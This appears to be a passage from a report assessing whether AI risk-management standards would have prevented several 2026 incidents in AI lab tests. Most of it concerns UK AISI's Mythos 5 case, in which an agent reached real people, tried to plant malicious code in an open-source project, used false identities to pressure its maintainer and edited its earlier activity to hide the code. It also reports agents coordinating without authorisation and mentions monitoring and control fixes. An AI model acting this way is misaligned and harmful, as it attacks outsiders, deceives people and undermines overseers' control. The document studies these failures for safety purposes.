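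A model-specific clause could have required OpenAI to stop a test as soon as isolated agents exchanged messages or reached the internet. Staff had found the message board by 27 June, so the clause would have required them to act by then, even without better detection. Such a rule could work like the shutdown function in a chemical plant, because a forbidden network connection is a much clearer trigger than a question about toxins. The rule would probably have prevented the break-in if the staff on duty had followed it.

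### Mythos 5 and the open-source project

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, which AISI carried out to compare two simulated computer networks that it uses to test models' hacking skills. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

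Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would do so again, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

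Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. In AISI's view, the deception was a by-product of the agent pursuing its task. The maintainer was not a developer, tester or user of the model, so a standard that defined deception only as misleading those groups would not cover this case.

AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access so that it could download tools, so the agent did not have to escape from its sandbox. AISI had considered the risk and accepted it for earlier models, but admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had not anticipated that an agent would use the connection to target people. AISI had thus identified part of the hazard, but its process failed at the review step. AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not finish the task without going beyond its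 limits. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They monitored AISI's systems in general but had no tool for watching this test as it ran. By the time they stopped the runs, AISI depended on the maintainer's caution to keep the malicious code out of the project.

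A generic clause in ISO/IEC 42001 fits this failure well. It requires an organisation to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and a much more capable model is arguably a significant change. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, four days before the first of the 19 actions, so a review that week could have drawn on a recent example of agents attacking outsiders during a cybersecurity test. The review might well have led AISI to restrict internet access, but the clause would have left that decision to AISI.

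A model-specific clause could have gone further by requiring organisations to block internet access by default whenever a model runs without its safeguards, and to monitor any exception live. That would probably have prevented most of the 19 actions.

A clause that only required giving the model clearer information would have been weaker. In October, UK AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. When the researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so their behaviour in real use remains uncertain. AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, and it lists this among the causes. Anthropic's own assessment called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

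Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents that Anthropic had found, all disclosed on 30 July. In these, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. In a later post, Anthropic put the number at four. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly connected the environment to the internet. This was an ordinary systematic failure, and a generic requirement to verify test equipment could have caught it without mentioning AI.

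### Why the cases cannot show whether certificates work

These incidents do not show that certificates are useless, because there are only a few cases and no comparable group of developers without risk procedures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

Counting incidents could favour careless organisations. OpenAI and AISI had monitoring that eventually raised an alarm, and both published what they found. A company with no monitoring might have had the same incidents and had nothing to report. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that no US federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents, although California's SB 53 requires some reports. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents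 and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. If companies also recorded how many tests they ran, researchers could at least compare how often incidents occur under different procedures.

The cases also provide no evidence about weapons uplift, because the agents acted on their own and nobody was using them to build a weapon. They show that models can have dangerous abilities long before release. A standard that applied only to finished products would not have covered the research prototype.

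### What the organisations changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 19 and 20 July. By 23 July, it had shut down the work using the prototype's family of models, apart from one little-used version that it found and stopped six days later. On 25 July, it halted all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. It then restricted internet access across its research systems. High-risk tests may no longer connect to the internet, directly or through another service. If a task needs web content, it can use only a store of saved pages. Two separate layers of controls enforce these limits, so a flaw in one should not let an agent get out.

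OpenAI also now expects staff to justify continuing an activity after a serious alert, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop. Automated monitors examine models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff of alerts within 30 minutes. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

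OpenAI estimates that the new monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But its staff had received a warning two weeks earlier, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the monitors. OpenAI later decided to require safety cases, which adds a check before staff start using a new model.

AISI stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Its testers must now justify internet access each time, and AISI is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour. By late September, AISI was publishing results from simulated attacks again, and on 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Anthropic also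 searched its own past tests, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew about.

Management system standards require these same activities: contain the problem, find the cause, look for similar cases and change the procedure. Their strength is that an organisation can do all of this even for a hazard that no committee foresaw. However, ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify which model behaviours count as a problem. OpenAI found that the agents' conduct did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and it is now writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Corrective action also begins only after someone notices that something has gone wrong, which would be too late for a weapon that kills thousands of people.

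The last step of corrective action is checking that it worked, and the results so far conflict. GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessor in the test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack. But on 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct. An auditor who saw only OpenAI's result could reasonably conclude that the company had fixed the problem.
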